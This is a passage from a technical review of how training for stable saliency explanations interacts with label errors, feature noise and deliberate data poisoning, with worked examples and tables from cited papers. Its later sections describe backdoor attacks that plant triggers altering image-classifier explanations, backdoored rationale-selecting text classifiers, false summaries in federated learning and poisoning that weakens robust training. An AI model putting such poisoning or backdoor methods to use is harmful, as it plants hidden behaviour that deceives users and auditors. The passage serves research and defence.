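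Jiao and colleagues object to training on Grad-CAM heatmaps for a similar reason. They also tested their own method by removing the selected regions from the image and measuring how much of the prediction remained. On ViT-B/16, training reduced this amount by 62 per cent, so the regions had become more important to the model as well as more stable. However, this score, like their others, relies on the region search used in training.

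*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) concludes that the right balance depends on the task. It also points out that stability is a property of a set of explanations, so making one explanation stable requires deciding what the explanations of neighbouring inputs should be.

### Steadier against noise, less steady against the output

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tested the cost of worst-case training on predictions in March 2026. It distinguishes two kinds of stability. Input-side stability is the visual similarity between the heatmaps of an image and a noisy copy with the same predicted class. Output-side stability compares the change in the explanation with the change in the class scores. Its measure, relative output stability, is the largest value near x of

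‖(g(x) − g(x′)) / g(x)‖ / ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖,

where s(x) is the list of class scores and the division in the numerator is feature by feature. Lower values are better, despite the name.

The remedy is a smoothing block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map slightly, recombines the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. This is meant to suppress fine fluctuations before later layers amplify them. The blur needs no extra term in the loss, so it needs no λ.

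| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Relative output stability, gradient | Relative output stability, integrated gradients | Faithfulness, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 11.03 | 7.26 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Worst-case | 79.9 | 67.7 | 13.12 | 9.19 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Worst-case, smoothed | 80.3 | 66.8 | 11.77 | 8.56 | 0.23 |
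| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 2.33 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case | 80.5 | 54.3 | 2.55 | 4.48 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-case, smoothed | 80.8 | 53.9 | 2.54 | 4.36 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 2.74 | 5.56 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Worst-case | 70.8 | 12.2 | 2.88 | 5.60 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette | Worst-case, smoothed | 66.6 | 13.5 | 2.77 | 5.57 | 0.19 |

The faithfulness score measures how much removing the highest-scoring pixels harms the prediction, so a higher score is better. Worst-case training improved input-side stability on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. It also concentrated the explanations on fewer pixels. Worst-case training reduced output-side stability on all three datasets, but smoothing recovered part of the loss.

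Training for stability greatly reduces accuracy. On Imagenette, worst-case training lowered accuracy by 25.5 points and smoothing lowered it by another 4.2, even though the training attack could shift each pixel by only one brightness level. Accuracy under attack was still only 13.5 per cent. This may be partly because the attack's search took steps twice as long as the largest permitted shift, so it could only jump between the extreme values. On the two smaller datasets, the search took 40 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so an update takes about 41 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Mehrpanah and colleagues used a single step, so their worst-case training took much less computation.

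The fall in output-side stability is hard to interpret because worst-case training also makes the class scores steadier. Suppose a small input change alters the explanation by 10 per cent and the class scores by 0.1, a ratio of 1. If training reduces these changes to 8 per cent and 0.05, the ratio rises to 1.6, although both have become more stable. Dividing by each feature's own score adds to the problem, because a pixel whose score rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one whose score rises from 1 to 2, and worst-case training produces many scores near zero.

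Some of the differences may also be chance. The paper compares the Gaussian blur with a plain average over a 3 × 3 window. But the formula it gives for the width of the Gaussian uses the width of the image instead of that of the window. For CIFAR-10 this makes the Gaussian so wide that its nine weights differ by less than 4 per cent, and the two filters are practically identical. Their scores for integrated gradients should therefore be almost the same, but they are 4.16 and 4.60. That gap is larger than the whole effect of worst-case training on CIFAR-10. (The 4.16 itself appears as 4.36 in the main results.)

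*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* also reports a study with people, which is rare in this field. In it, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient heatmaps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They scored the heatmaps from 1 to 5 without knowing which network had produced each one.

| Rating | Ordinary | Worst-case | Worst-case, smoothed |
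|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Participants compared the three heatmaps side by side. The smoothed one was easiest to understand for 58 per cent of them, while 27 per cent chose the one from plain worst-case training and 15 per cent chose the one from ordinary training. Most of the improvement in trust came from worst-case training, and smoothing added only 0.06.

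These ratings show that people prefer clean heatmaps, but not that these heatmaps helped them judge the model. Participants trusted the ordinary networks least, even though those networks were about ten points more accurate than the other two on both datasets. This is worrying for users who have to decide when to rely on a prediction.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose λ. In the solved example with a real ripple, every increase in λ raises the error, so a search for the best accuracy always returns λ = 0, however much the user values stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues tried a grid of settings and favoured those with higher accuracy on images held out from training. This works when the penalty also reduces overfitting, but it selects too weak a penalty when stability lowers accuracy.

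A more sensible approach is to set a requirement for either accuracy or stability and optimise the other. If the largest stability ratio in the sine model must not exceed 20, the smallest sufficient λ is about 0.0000012, which gives an error of 0.0007. Among the selected CIFAR-10 results of Dombrowski and colleagues, the most accurate network has no Hessian penalty and a correlation of 0.49 between explanations. The most stable network with at least 86 per cent accuracy has a penalty weight of 0.0001 and a correlation of 0.88.

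The search for λ has to be repeated for each network and dataset. For the same explicit penalty, Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a λ of 0.1 for both networks on Imagenette, 0.001 on STL-10 and 0.00000001 for a small transformer without softmax on CIFAR-10. The search is also slow, because each candidate λ requires a complete run of the slower training. Chen and colleagues designed R2ET partly to avoid the heavier computation of worst-case training, which they also fear could lead to an arms race with attackers, but R2ET has two weights to choose.

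### The largest networks tested

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used only convolutional networks, the largest with about 36 million parameters, and lists transformers and vision–language models as future work. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million parameters, but they trained it on Imagenette, which has fewer than 10,000 training images. They had not tested full ImageNet or pretrained transformers, although most people who use transformers use pretrained ones.

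Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, including a ViT-L/16 with about 300 million parameters on 100 ImageNet classes, and a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-B on all 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by no more than 0.30 points. But their penalty concerns flips, rotations and similar transformations, so these results don't show how much accuracy networks of that size would lose if their explanations were stabilised against small pixel changes.

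## What label errors and noise do to a stable explanation

Accuracy in these comparisons measures how often a network's predictions match the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are right. If the labels are wrong, a smoothness penalty can stabilise the explanation of a wrong pattern.

### Where the training data enter

Each training record is a pair (xᵢ, ỹᵢ), where the tilde marks a label that may be wrong. In the training objective L + λΩ, the records supply the labels for L and the points at which the program computes Ω. They also indirectly supply the reference explanation g(xᵢ), because a method that keeps g(x′) close to g(xᵢ) computes both from a model trained on the same labels. Worst-case training varies the input near xᵢ but keeps the label ỹᵢ. The objective has no term to account for a record that is itself wrong.

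The clean-data assumption is that the recorded inputs are correct and that, at every input, the recorded labels have the same distribution as the true ones. With squared error, the recorded labels only have to have the right average at each input, so mistakes that cancel out on average there do no lasting harm if there are enough records.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining model by five conditions, none of which refers to the training data. The formal assumptions that Wicker and colleagues state for their certificates don't refer to it either.

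Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola came closest to acknowledging the assumption of clean data when they prepared the COMPAS dataset. Some defendants had identical records but different labels, so they removed every record whose label differed from the label of at least 80 per cent of the other identical records. If eight of ten identical defendants are labelled "high risk" and two "low risk", the filter removes the two. If the split is seven to three, all ten stay, because each "low risk" label differs from only seven of the other nine, or 78 per cent. They blamed inconsistent records for the relatively low accuracy of both their network and logistic regression on this dataset.

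A smoothness penalty could not have replaced the filter. The model gives identical inputs the same prediction and the same explanation at every value of λ, so it cannot match all their labels when those labels differ.

The filter also assumes that the majority is right. If most of the identical records are wrong, it deletes the correct ones. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since two defendants can differ in something that the dataset leaves out. In the example with eight and two, filtering raises the best estimate of the probability of "high risk" from 0.8 to 1. The filter needs exact duplicates, which are common in a table with a few coarse columns but rare among photographs.

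### A stable explanation of the wrong pattern

Suppose the truth is y = x₁, but 10 per cent of the labels, chosen at random, read x₁ + 5x₂. The average recorded label at any input is then

0.9 x₁ + 0.1 (x₁ + 5x₂) = x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and with enough data this is what least squares learns. The gradient explanation is (1, 0.5) everywhere.

Because the model is linear, a curvature penalty is zero and a worst-case search finds no change in the gradient. The penalty for self-explaining networks is also zero if the coefficients are (1, 0.5). Increasing λ therefore changes nothing. The explanation is perfectly stable and faithful to the model, since raising x₂ by 1 raises the output by 0.5. But it is wrong about the world, where x₂ has no effect.

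Held-out data do not reveal the mistake if they contain the same errors. The table assumes x₂ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Model | Mean squared error, recorded labels | Mean squared error, true labels | Mean absolute error, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

An engineer who compared the two models by squared error on recorded labels would choose the wrong one. Comparing them by absolute error would identify the right one, because the median label at each input minimises absolute error, and 90 per cent of the labels at each input are correct. The solution here is to change the prediction loss L, not the penalty Ω. This would fail wherever more than half of the labels were wrong in the same direction.

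A penalty on the size of the gradient would shrink both coefficients, as it did for 3x₁ + 4x₂. If x₁ also has variance 1 and is independent of x₂, both coefficients shrink by the same factor, so the false feature's coefficient is still half the true one's.

### Errors that make a model bend

A label error makes an explanation unstable when the model has to bend to fit it. Suppose the training points for a single feature are 0.1 apart and every true label is 0, but one is recorded as 1 by mistake. A flexible model that fits every label must rise to 1 at that point and return to 0 by the next. Its average slope changes from +10 before the mislabelled point to −10 after it, so the explanation reverses there.

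We can measure the curvature at each training point by the second difference, which compares the output with its two neighbours. For a bump of height a, the second differences at the faulty point and its neighbours are −200a, 100a and 100a. If training can change only the height of the bump, it minimises

(1 − a)² + 60,000 λ a², so a = 1 / (1 + 60,000 λ).

With λ = 0.00015, the error's height falls from 1 to 0.1 and its slopes from ±10 to ±1. The same penalty shrinks the real pattern, a broad wave sin(2x), by only about 0.2 per cent.

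That result holds only if the error is narrow. If the labels along a whole stretch of inputs were wrong by sin(2x), the penalty would leave 99.8 per cent of the error in place.

### How steep a model must be to fit noise

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness (2021) concerns models that fit scattered noise of this kind. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) restates the law with explicit constants. The setting is n training records with d features each, and a family of models with p adjustable parameters.

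The noise condition is that labels must vary even among identical inputs. The noise level is the average of that variance,

σ² = E[Var(y | x)] > 0,

which is the lowest mean squared error that any model can achieve on new data. A model fits below the noise level if its error on the training data is σ² − ε or less, for some positive margin ε. It has then partly memorised the random errors. The law states that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, such a model must satisfy

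Lip(f) ≥ ε √(nd/p),

where Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it.

The law also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, as many high-dimensional distributions do. This means that a function with gentle slopes is nearly constant on most inputs. Specifically, the share of d-dimensional inputs on which a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most 4 per cent of inputs. With L = 7, the bound is above 100 per cent, so it places no limit on the share.

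Memorising noise takes either steep slopes or many parameters. To match random errors, the output has to rise and fall with them from one training input to the next. A function with gentle slopes gives nearly the same output on most inputs, so it can hardly match the errors. With more parameters, training has more functions to choose from, and one of them may happen to match the errors without being steep.

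MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a network with a million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 7, and it falls to 1 at about 47 million parameters. These figures illustrate how the limit scales, but they aren't estimates of how steep a real network must be. Peter's explicit constant of 1/512 turns the 7 into about 0.013 times ε, and the logarithmic factors reduce it further.

The dependence on d also rests on isoperimetry, which real images may not satisfy. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that requirement. According to Peter, its limit for networks with polynomially bounded weights is of order ε√(n/p), without the factor d. This lowers the 7 to 0.24. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee that a function changes gently. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model, random features, remained sensitive to small input changes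 at every size.

Even a sharp version of the law would concern the function's slope, whereas the stability of an explanation depends on its curvature. For example, the function 7x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 7, but its gradient never changes. A steep slope does require curvature if the output must stay between −1 and 1 for all inputs. A slope of S would soon take the output outside that range if it didn't change, so the second derivative has to reach at least S²/2 somewhere. This minimum is 24.5 for a slope of 7, but close to zero for the slopes that Peter's constants guarantee.

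The law also does not apply to the contaminated linear model. At a given x₂, the labels have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 25x₂², which averages 2.25. The model x₁ + 0.5x₂ has exactly this error on the recorded labels, so it fits at the noise level and not below it. Its explanation is wrong even though it has memorised nothing.

### Error rates that depend on the features

In classification, the effect on an explanation depends on which records have wrong labels. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, studied accuracy, but their formulas have direct consequences for gradients. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, every record is equally likely to be affected, and each of the c − 1 wrong classes is equally likely. If m*(x) is the true probability of a class, the probability according to the recorded labels is

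m(x) = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) m*(x) + ε/(c − 1).

The last term is constant, so differentiating gives

∇m(x) = (1 − cε/(c − 1)) ∇m*(x).

If a model learns these probabilities correctly, its gradient points in the right direction but is too short. With two classes and 10 per cent wrong labels, every slope shrinks to 80 per cent of its true size, so the features keep their ranking. If the error rate ε exceeds (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes, the scaling factor turns negative and the explanation reverses. Oyen and colleagues call this threshold the tipping point. It is 90 per cent for ten classes and 99.9 per cent for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

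Uniform label noise makes an explanation look more stable when stability is measured as a distance between explanations. With two classes and a quarter of the labels flipped, every gradient and every change in a gradient is half as large, so the stability ratio also halves. When half the labels are flipped, the gradient is zero everywhere, so the explanation is perfectly stable but contains no information.

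Label errors can also depend on the true class, as when annotators often label a 7 as a 1. Oyen and colleagues show that the tipping point can then be as low as 50 per cent, however many classes there are. These errors also mix part of the gradient for "7" into the gradient for "1", which can change its direction when there are more than two classes.

The most harmful errors depend on the features. Let the error rate ε(x) vary with the input in a problem with two classes. The product rule then gives

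∇m = (1 − 2ε) ∇m* + (1 − 2m*) ∇ε.

The second term adds any feature that affects the error rate to the explanation. Suppose x₁ is a biomarker for a disease and x₂ is the age of the laboratory's equipment. The disease depends only on x₁, but older equipment produces more wrong diagnoses. At an input with m* = 0.9, ∇m* = (0.2, 0), ε = 0.1 and ∇ε = (0, 0.1), the learned gradient is (0.16, −0.08), so the equipment's score is half as large as the biomarker's. If the error rate changes gradually with age, fitting it requires little curvature, and a smoothness penalty leaves the equipment's score largely intact.

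Oyen and colleagues tested label errors that depend on the features, using a small neural network and artificial data with two features and up to ten classes. When they flipped the labels of the records farthest from the true boundaries between classes, accuracy fell significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of the labels wrong. Recent methods for coping with label noise also lost accuracy when the errors depended on the features. The researchers consider such errors more realistic than uniform ones, because people mislabel blurred images and contradictory test results more often than clear cases.

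### Wrong labels and explanations of graphs

In *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise*, Zhong, Jiang and Mottin (2023) trained graph neural networks on data with a growing share of wrong labels. They used two standard tools to find the parts of each graph that mattered to the prediction. To measure faithfulness, they removed those parts and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, with a larger fall indicating a more faithful explanation.

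The next table shows the paper's results for one type of network and one tool, GNNExplainer, on two datasets with two classes each. MUTAG contains molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, and BA-Multi-Shapes contains artificial graphs. The test labels were unaltered. The "expected" columns, which are not from the paper, show the faithfulness without noise multiplied by |1 − 2ε|, the factor by which uniform noise shrinks differences in probability between two classes.

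| Labels flipped (%) | MUTAG accuracy | MUTAG faithfulness | Expected | BA-Multi-Shapes accuracy | BA-Multi-Shapes faithfulness | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.375 | – | 0.970 | 0.479 | – |
| 25 | 0.768 | 0.142 | 0.188 | 0.955 | 0.230 | 0.240 |
| 50 | 0.543 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.510 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.244 | 0.290 | 0.188 | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.189 | 0.405 | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.522 | 0.479 |

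Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy on BA-Multi-Shapes by 1.5 points and cut faithfulness by more than half. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a network's robustness to label noise does not carry over to its explanations. They suggest this is mainly because the noise changes the predicted probabilities in a way that accuracy does not measure.

The factor |1 − 2ε| supports that suggestion but also weakens the conclusion. On the artificial graphs, it accounts for nearly all of the fall in score at 25 per cent label noise. A tool that marked the same parts of each graph as before would have lost half its score only because the network had become less confident. The factor fits the MUTAG results less closely, and there the tool may really have chosen worse parts.

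It also explains the recovery at high noise levels. When all the labels are flipped, the network uses the same features to predict the opposite class with full confidence. In one MUTAG molecule, the second tool, PGExplainer, missed the important NO₂ groups when half the labels were flipped but found them again when all of them were.

Zhong and colleagues rejected another measure because its scores improved as the labels became useless. That measure keeps only the important parts of the input and rewards a small change in the model's predicted probability. Their preferred measure also depends on the model's confidence, but in the opposite direction. They did not compare the explanations of similar inputs, so the experiment tests faithfulness, not stability.

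### Noise in the features

Measurement errors in the inputs can also produce a smooth but misleading model. Suppose again that y = x₁, and that a second feature, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both features have variance 1. If the data contain x₁ with random measurement error of variance 0.36 and x₂ without error, least squares learns coefficients of 0.5 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂.

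The curvature is zero, so a curvature penalty again changes nothing. Whether the explanation is wrong depends on its purpose. The second feature improves the prediction for someone who has only the noisy measurement of x₁, but the score of 0.4 is misleading for a scientist who wants to know what determines y.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained models on data to which they had added columns of random noise, up to ten for every real feature. They grouped the test inputs by epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little relevant data. For a random forest, they measured it by how much the individual trees' predictions differed. The noise columns received a much larger share of the SHAP scores for the most uncertain inputs.

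In a separate experiment, they added noise to the inputs after training and compared the feature rankings before and after. Explanations were most stable for inputs with low uncertainty, slightly less stable for the middle group and far less stable for the most uncertain group. This held at every noise level on all three tabular datasets they tested this way.

They also report strong correlations between average uncertainty and average instability as noise increases, including a perfect rank correlation on images of tomato leaves. This is weaker evidence because more noise both raises uncertainty and disturbs explanations. The two averages would rise together even if uncertainty could not identify which inputs had unstable explanations. Comparing groups at a fixed noise level avoids this problem.

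Uncertainty was least useful on a wine dataset whose quality labels came from people's judgments. When Mikriukov and colleagues kept only the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, at least 99.6 per cent of the remaining explanations were stable by their criterion on the bean and rice datasets, but only 73.5 per cent were on the wine dataset. They attribute the weaker result to noise from subjective labels. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the experiments did not introduce label errors. The models were also trained without a smoothness penalty, so it is unknown whether one would have helped with the uncertain inputs.

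### Whether an explanation can expose wrong labels

If stable explanations of wrong patterns are a risk, someone has to notice those patterns. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature attributions help with this. They flipped 10 per cent of the training labels in a dataset of birds and dogs and trained a convolutional network on it. For each mislabelled training image, they compared the network's heatmap with that of a network trained on the correct label. The structural similarity of the two heatmaps (1 means identical) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested, so a person looking at the heatmap would probably not have guessed that the label was wrong.

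One reason may be that the network did not fit many of the wrong labels, but this can't be the full explanation. If its training accuracy of 93.2 per cent was measured on labels that included the flipped ones, the network must have reproduced at least about a third of the wrong labels, because matching only the correct ones would have given at most 90 per cent.

The gradient heatmaps may also hide the difference because they show absolute values. When the probabilities of "dog" and "bird" add up to 1, their gradients are the same except that every sign is reversed, so the absolute values are identical. Such a map can show that the animal's head affected the prediction, but not which class it supported.

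The results were different when the labels were right and the pictures misleading. Adebayo and colleagues placed all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to recognise the backgrounds, and the heatmaps highlighted them. The 54 participants in a study were still unsure about this network. They firmly rejected a network trained on wrong labels, but mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps.

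Wicker and colleagues tested whether training for stability makes such patterns easier to see. In their two financial datasets, they gave the favourable label to a randomly chosen share p of the majority group and the unfavourable label to the same share of the minority group. If both groups originally received the favourable label at a rate q, the majority's rate becomes q + p(1 − q) and the minority's becomes q(1 − p), a difference of exactly p. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.2, the rates are 44 and 24 per cent. Prejudiced decisions in past records could produce the same gap.

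They then measured the sensitive feature's share of the explanation, which is the absolute size of its slope divided by the total for all features. The bias was much easier to see in the explanations of networks trained with their certified method than in those of the others. Wicker and colleagues say this is likely because the certified local linearity makes the explanations better calibrated.

A penalty that favours linear functions could also raise the sensitive feature's share without changing its slope. The penalty does not discourage a constant gap between two groups, because that is a linear effect, but it does suppress nonlinear effects. If those belong to other features, the sensitive feature's share rises. Comparing the slope with the known gap p would distinguish the two explanations.

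Either way, the training left the bias uncorrected but made it visible to people who had the sensitive feature among the inputs and knew that it should not count. Similarly, in the contaminated linear model, (1, 0.5) is a useful warning only to someone who knows that x₂ is irrelevant. Anyone else would mistake it for a real effect of x₂. Wicker and colleagues recommend their method as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation.

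When nobody knows in advance which features should matter, it may be more useful to inspect the training examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. In its experiments, this identified both training examples that caused misclassifications and small patches that a network had used as a shortcut. An engineer could correct or remove such examples before training with a smoothness penalty.

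## Deliberately corrupted training data and models

Accidental label errors rarely fall where they do the most harm, but an attacker who deliberately corrupts training data (data poisoning) can choose which records to change. The attacker may want to weaken the whole model or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen mark, such as a small square in the corner of a photograph.

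### What the attacker can change

An attacker may be able to alter a trained model's inputs, alter its training data, or control the training itself. Smoothness penalties address only altered inputs, and they rely on the training data and procedure being free of tampering.

Baniecki and Biecek also list attacks that corrupt the data an explanation method relies on without changing the model. For example, for the model f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the SHAP value is 6 if the reference data average 0, but only 3 if an attacker shifts that average to 1. A curvature penalty can't prevent this, because this model's curvature is already zero.

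According to the survey, an attacker can poison the training data to change the model and alter its explanations for a chosen set of inputs, such as those in one class. The survey lists regularisation during training among the defences against attacks on explanations, including poisoning and backdoors. But the penalties in the earlier sections mainly address altered inputs, although the method of Wicker and colleagues also covers small changes to the weights.

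Someone who controls training chooses the loss, and can therefore leave out the smoothness penalty or keep it so that the corrupted model passes a stability test.

### Why a small ball does not contain a visible mark

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) point out in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that a marked image is also an altered version of the original, at a measurable distance from it. Their marks on ImageNet photographs were 30 by 30 pixels. Changing each of such a mark's 2,700 colour values by half the pixel range would move the image a Euclidean distance of about 26. The pixel certificates described earlier had a standard radius of 0.10, so they can be correct and still not apply to the marked image.

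A model can also be perfectly smooth around both marked and unmarked inputs. Let m be 0 without the mark and 1 with it, and take

f(x₁, x₂, m) = (1 − s(m)) x₁ + s(m) x₂,

where s(m) is 0 up to m = 0.4, rises smoothly to 1 at m = 0.6 and stays there.

| x₁ | x₂ | m | Output | Gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |

The mark transfers all the importance from x₁ to x₂ and leaves the output unchanged. A curvature penalty is zero at both inputs, and a worst-case search within a distance of 0.3 finds no change in the explanation. Raising λ therefore has no effect. If the training data include marked examples, the penalty applies to them too and helps keep the planted explanation stable.

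A limit on the stability ratio between all pairs of inputs would restrict such behaviour, but the limit would have to be very low. The gradient in the example changes by 1.41 over a distance of 26, which requires an average ratio of only 0.05.

### Planted behaviour that alters explanations

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, planted this kind of behaviour in a ResNet-20 that classified 91.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They assumed the attacker controls training. Depending on the version of the attack, the mark changed only the explanation, only the prediction, or both. They measured accuracy, how often the mark produced the attacker's class, and how closely the explanations matched the ones the attacker wanted.

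When the mark changed both prediction and explanation, it produced the attacker's class at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed between 91 and 92 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. The explanations were harder to control than the predictions. They came close to a fixed pattern, with a mean squared error below 0.1, but the error was above 1 when the target was the opposite of the original explanation.

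The corruption also left more traces when the explanations were plain gradients than when they came from Grad-CAM or a method based on relevance propagation. In one experiment where the mark was meant to change only the explanation, accuracy on marked images fell to 81.6 per cent for gradients and about 89 per cent for the other two methods. For unmarked images, the gradient explanations differed from the original network's much more than the other methods' explanations did. A user could detect that difference only by comparing the two networks, and someone who receives a corrupted model seldom has the original.

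Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, note that these attacks were published without any defence, so the attack experiments did not test a smoothness penalty. When they tried softplus activations as a defence, the explanations of marked images remained very different from the original ones, with a median rank correlation below 0.3 for Grad-CAM and a related method. This is only indirect evidence about penalties, because softplus lowers curvature without adding a term to the loss.

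### Corrupted rationales

Some text classifiers first select a few words or sentences, called a rationale, and then predict from the rationale alone. In *Backdooring Rationalization* (AAAI 2026), Kong, Jiang and colleagues studied an attacker who knows the model and controls its training. They corrupted the training texts, the labels and the human-annotated rationales, then measured accuracy, the agreement between the model's rationales and human ones, and how often the words they had planted produced the class the attacker wanted.

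Simpler backdoors often failed because the selection step filtered out the planted words, but one designed for these models succeeded every time in the main experiments. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the corrupted model did slightly better than the clean one on unmarked texts when it selected whole sentences, with accuracy of 70.3 per cent against 69.7 and agreement with human rationales of 43.1 against 42.3. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the success rate is less impressive because the clean model already gave the attacker's class for 64 to 75 per cent of marked texts.

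Kong and colleagues tested four defences, none of which was a smoothness penalty. The attack's success rate stayed between 83 and 100 per cent against all of them, including a form of adversarial training. A smoothness penalty would need some adaptation here, because words can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can.

The agreement with human rationales shows only that the explanations resemble what people chose, though Kong and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the explanations remain faithful. For marked texts, the explanation may still correctly identify the cause of the wrong prediction, because the model learns to include the planted words in its rationale. An attentive reader could notice the odd words, whereas the planted heatmaps on CIFAR-10 could direct attention away from the mark.

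### False summaries in federated learning

In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026), each participant also sends the server a short summary of the features that matter for each class. The server takes the median for each feature and returns the result. A penalty pulls every participant's explanations towards this shared summary. The explanations come from a simpler copy of the model, and the penalty doesn't affect the model itself.

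In the test, malicious participants sent summaries that exaggerated chosen features. The researchers measured how many of the 128 highest-scoring pixels changed in MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each.

| Malicious participants (%) | Top pixels changed, shared median (%) | Top pixels changed, four other methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.8–1.6 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 38.3 |
| 30 | 21.1 | 38.3 |
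| 40 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

A median resists a few extreme values. If four honest participants report 0.19, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 and a malicious one reports 1.00, the mean is 0.36 but the median is still 0.20. The protection weakens well before half the participants are malicious. If four out of ten are malicious and report very high values, the median falls between the two highest honest values, which can be far from the typical honest value when honest participants disagree.

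The figures need to be read with caution. The experiments had eight participants, so 10 per cent would be 0.8 of a participant. The identical results for the four other methods suggest that the attack's effect had reached its maximum.

Wasif and colleagues' penalty compares each participant's explanations with the shared summary, not with the explanations of neighbouring inputs, so they did not test a smoothness penalty. If the shared summary is false, their penalty would pull honest participants towards it.

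### Poisoning that weakens robust training

Poisoning can also defeat training meant to make a model robust. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) altered every training image by at most 8 brightness levels and left all the labels correct. They then applied standard worst-case training on predictions, also with a radius of 8 levels.

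| Dataset | Accuracy, clean data (%) | Accuracy, poisoned data (%) | Accuracy under attack, clean data (%) | Accuracy under attack, poisoned data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0 | 96.1 | 50.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3 | 55.9 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

Ordinary accuracy rose on all four datasets while accuracy under attack fell, so an engineer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought the poisoned data were better.

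The theory behind the result concerns features that help predict the class but are easy to disturb. Suppose a feature normally points towards the right class by 0.1, and an attacker can shift it by 0.2. Worst-case training subtracts 0.2, which leaves the feature pointing towards the wrong class by 0.1, so the model learns to ignore it. If poisoning has raised the 0.1 to 0.3 in the training data, the same subtraction leaves 0.1 towards the right class, so the model learns to use the feature. When the model is in use, the feature is back at 0.1 and an attacker can reverse it.

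As with the contaminated labels, the classifier in this theory is linear, so it has no curvature for a penalty to reduce. Here, however, the predictions are fragile.

Training with a larger radius counters the poisoning. In the example, with a radius of 0.3, the trained model again does not use the feature. In general, if poisoning moves each input by at most ε, a radius of 2ε is enough, because the ball of radius 2ε around the poisoned input contains the ball of radius ε around the original. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14 levels raised accuracy under attack from 35.4 to 48.6 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 88.1 to 80.0 per cent.

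Tao and colleagues measured only predictions, but the same geometry applies to training that limits changes in explanations. If moving up to 2ε from the poisoned input changes the explanation by at most c, then moving up to ε from the original input changes it by at most 2c. The larger radius would keep the explanation stable, but it wouldn't ensure that the model had learned the right pattern from the poisoned data.

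The attack works only if the attacker controls most of the dataset. When 80 per cent of the images were clean, accuracy under a somewhat weaker attack was 50.6 per cent, the same as with entirely clean data. It fell to 43.7 per cent when only 20 per cent were clean.

### Using a smoothed classifier to find marks

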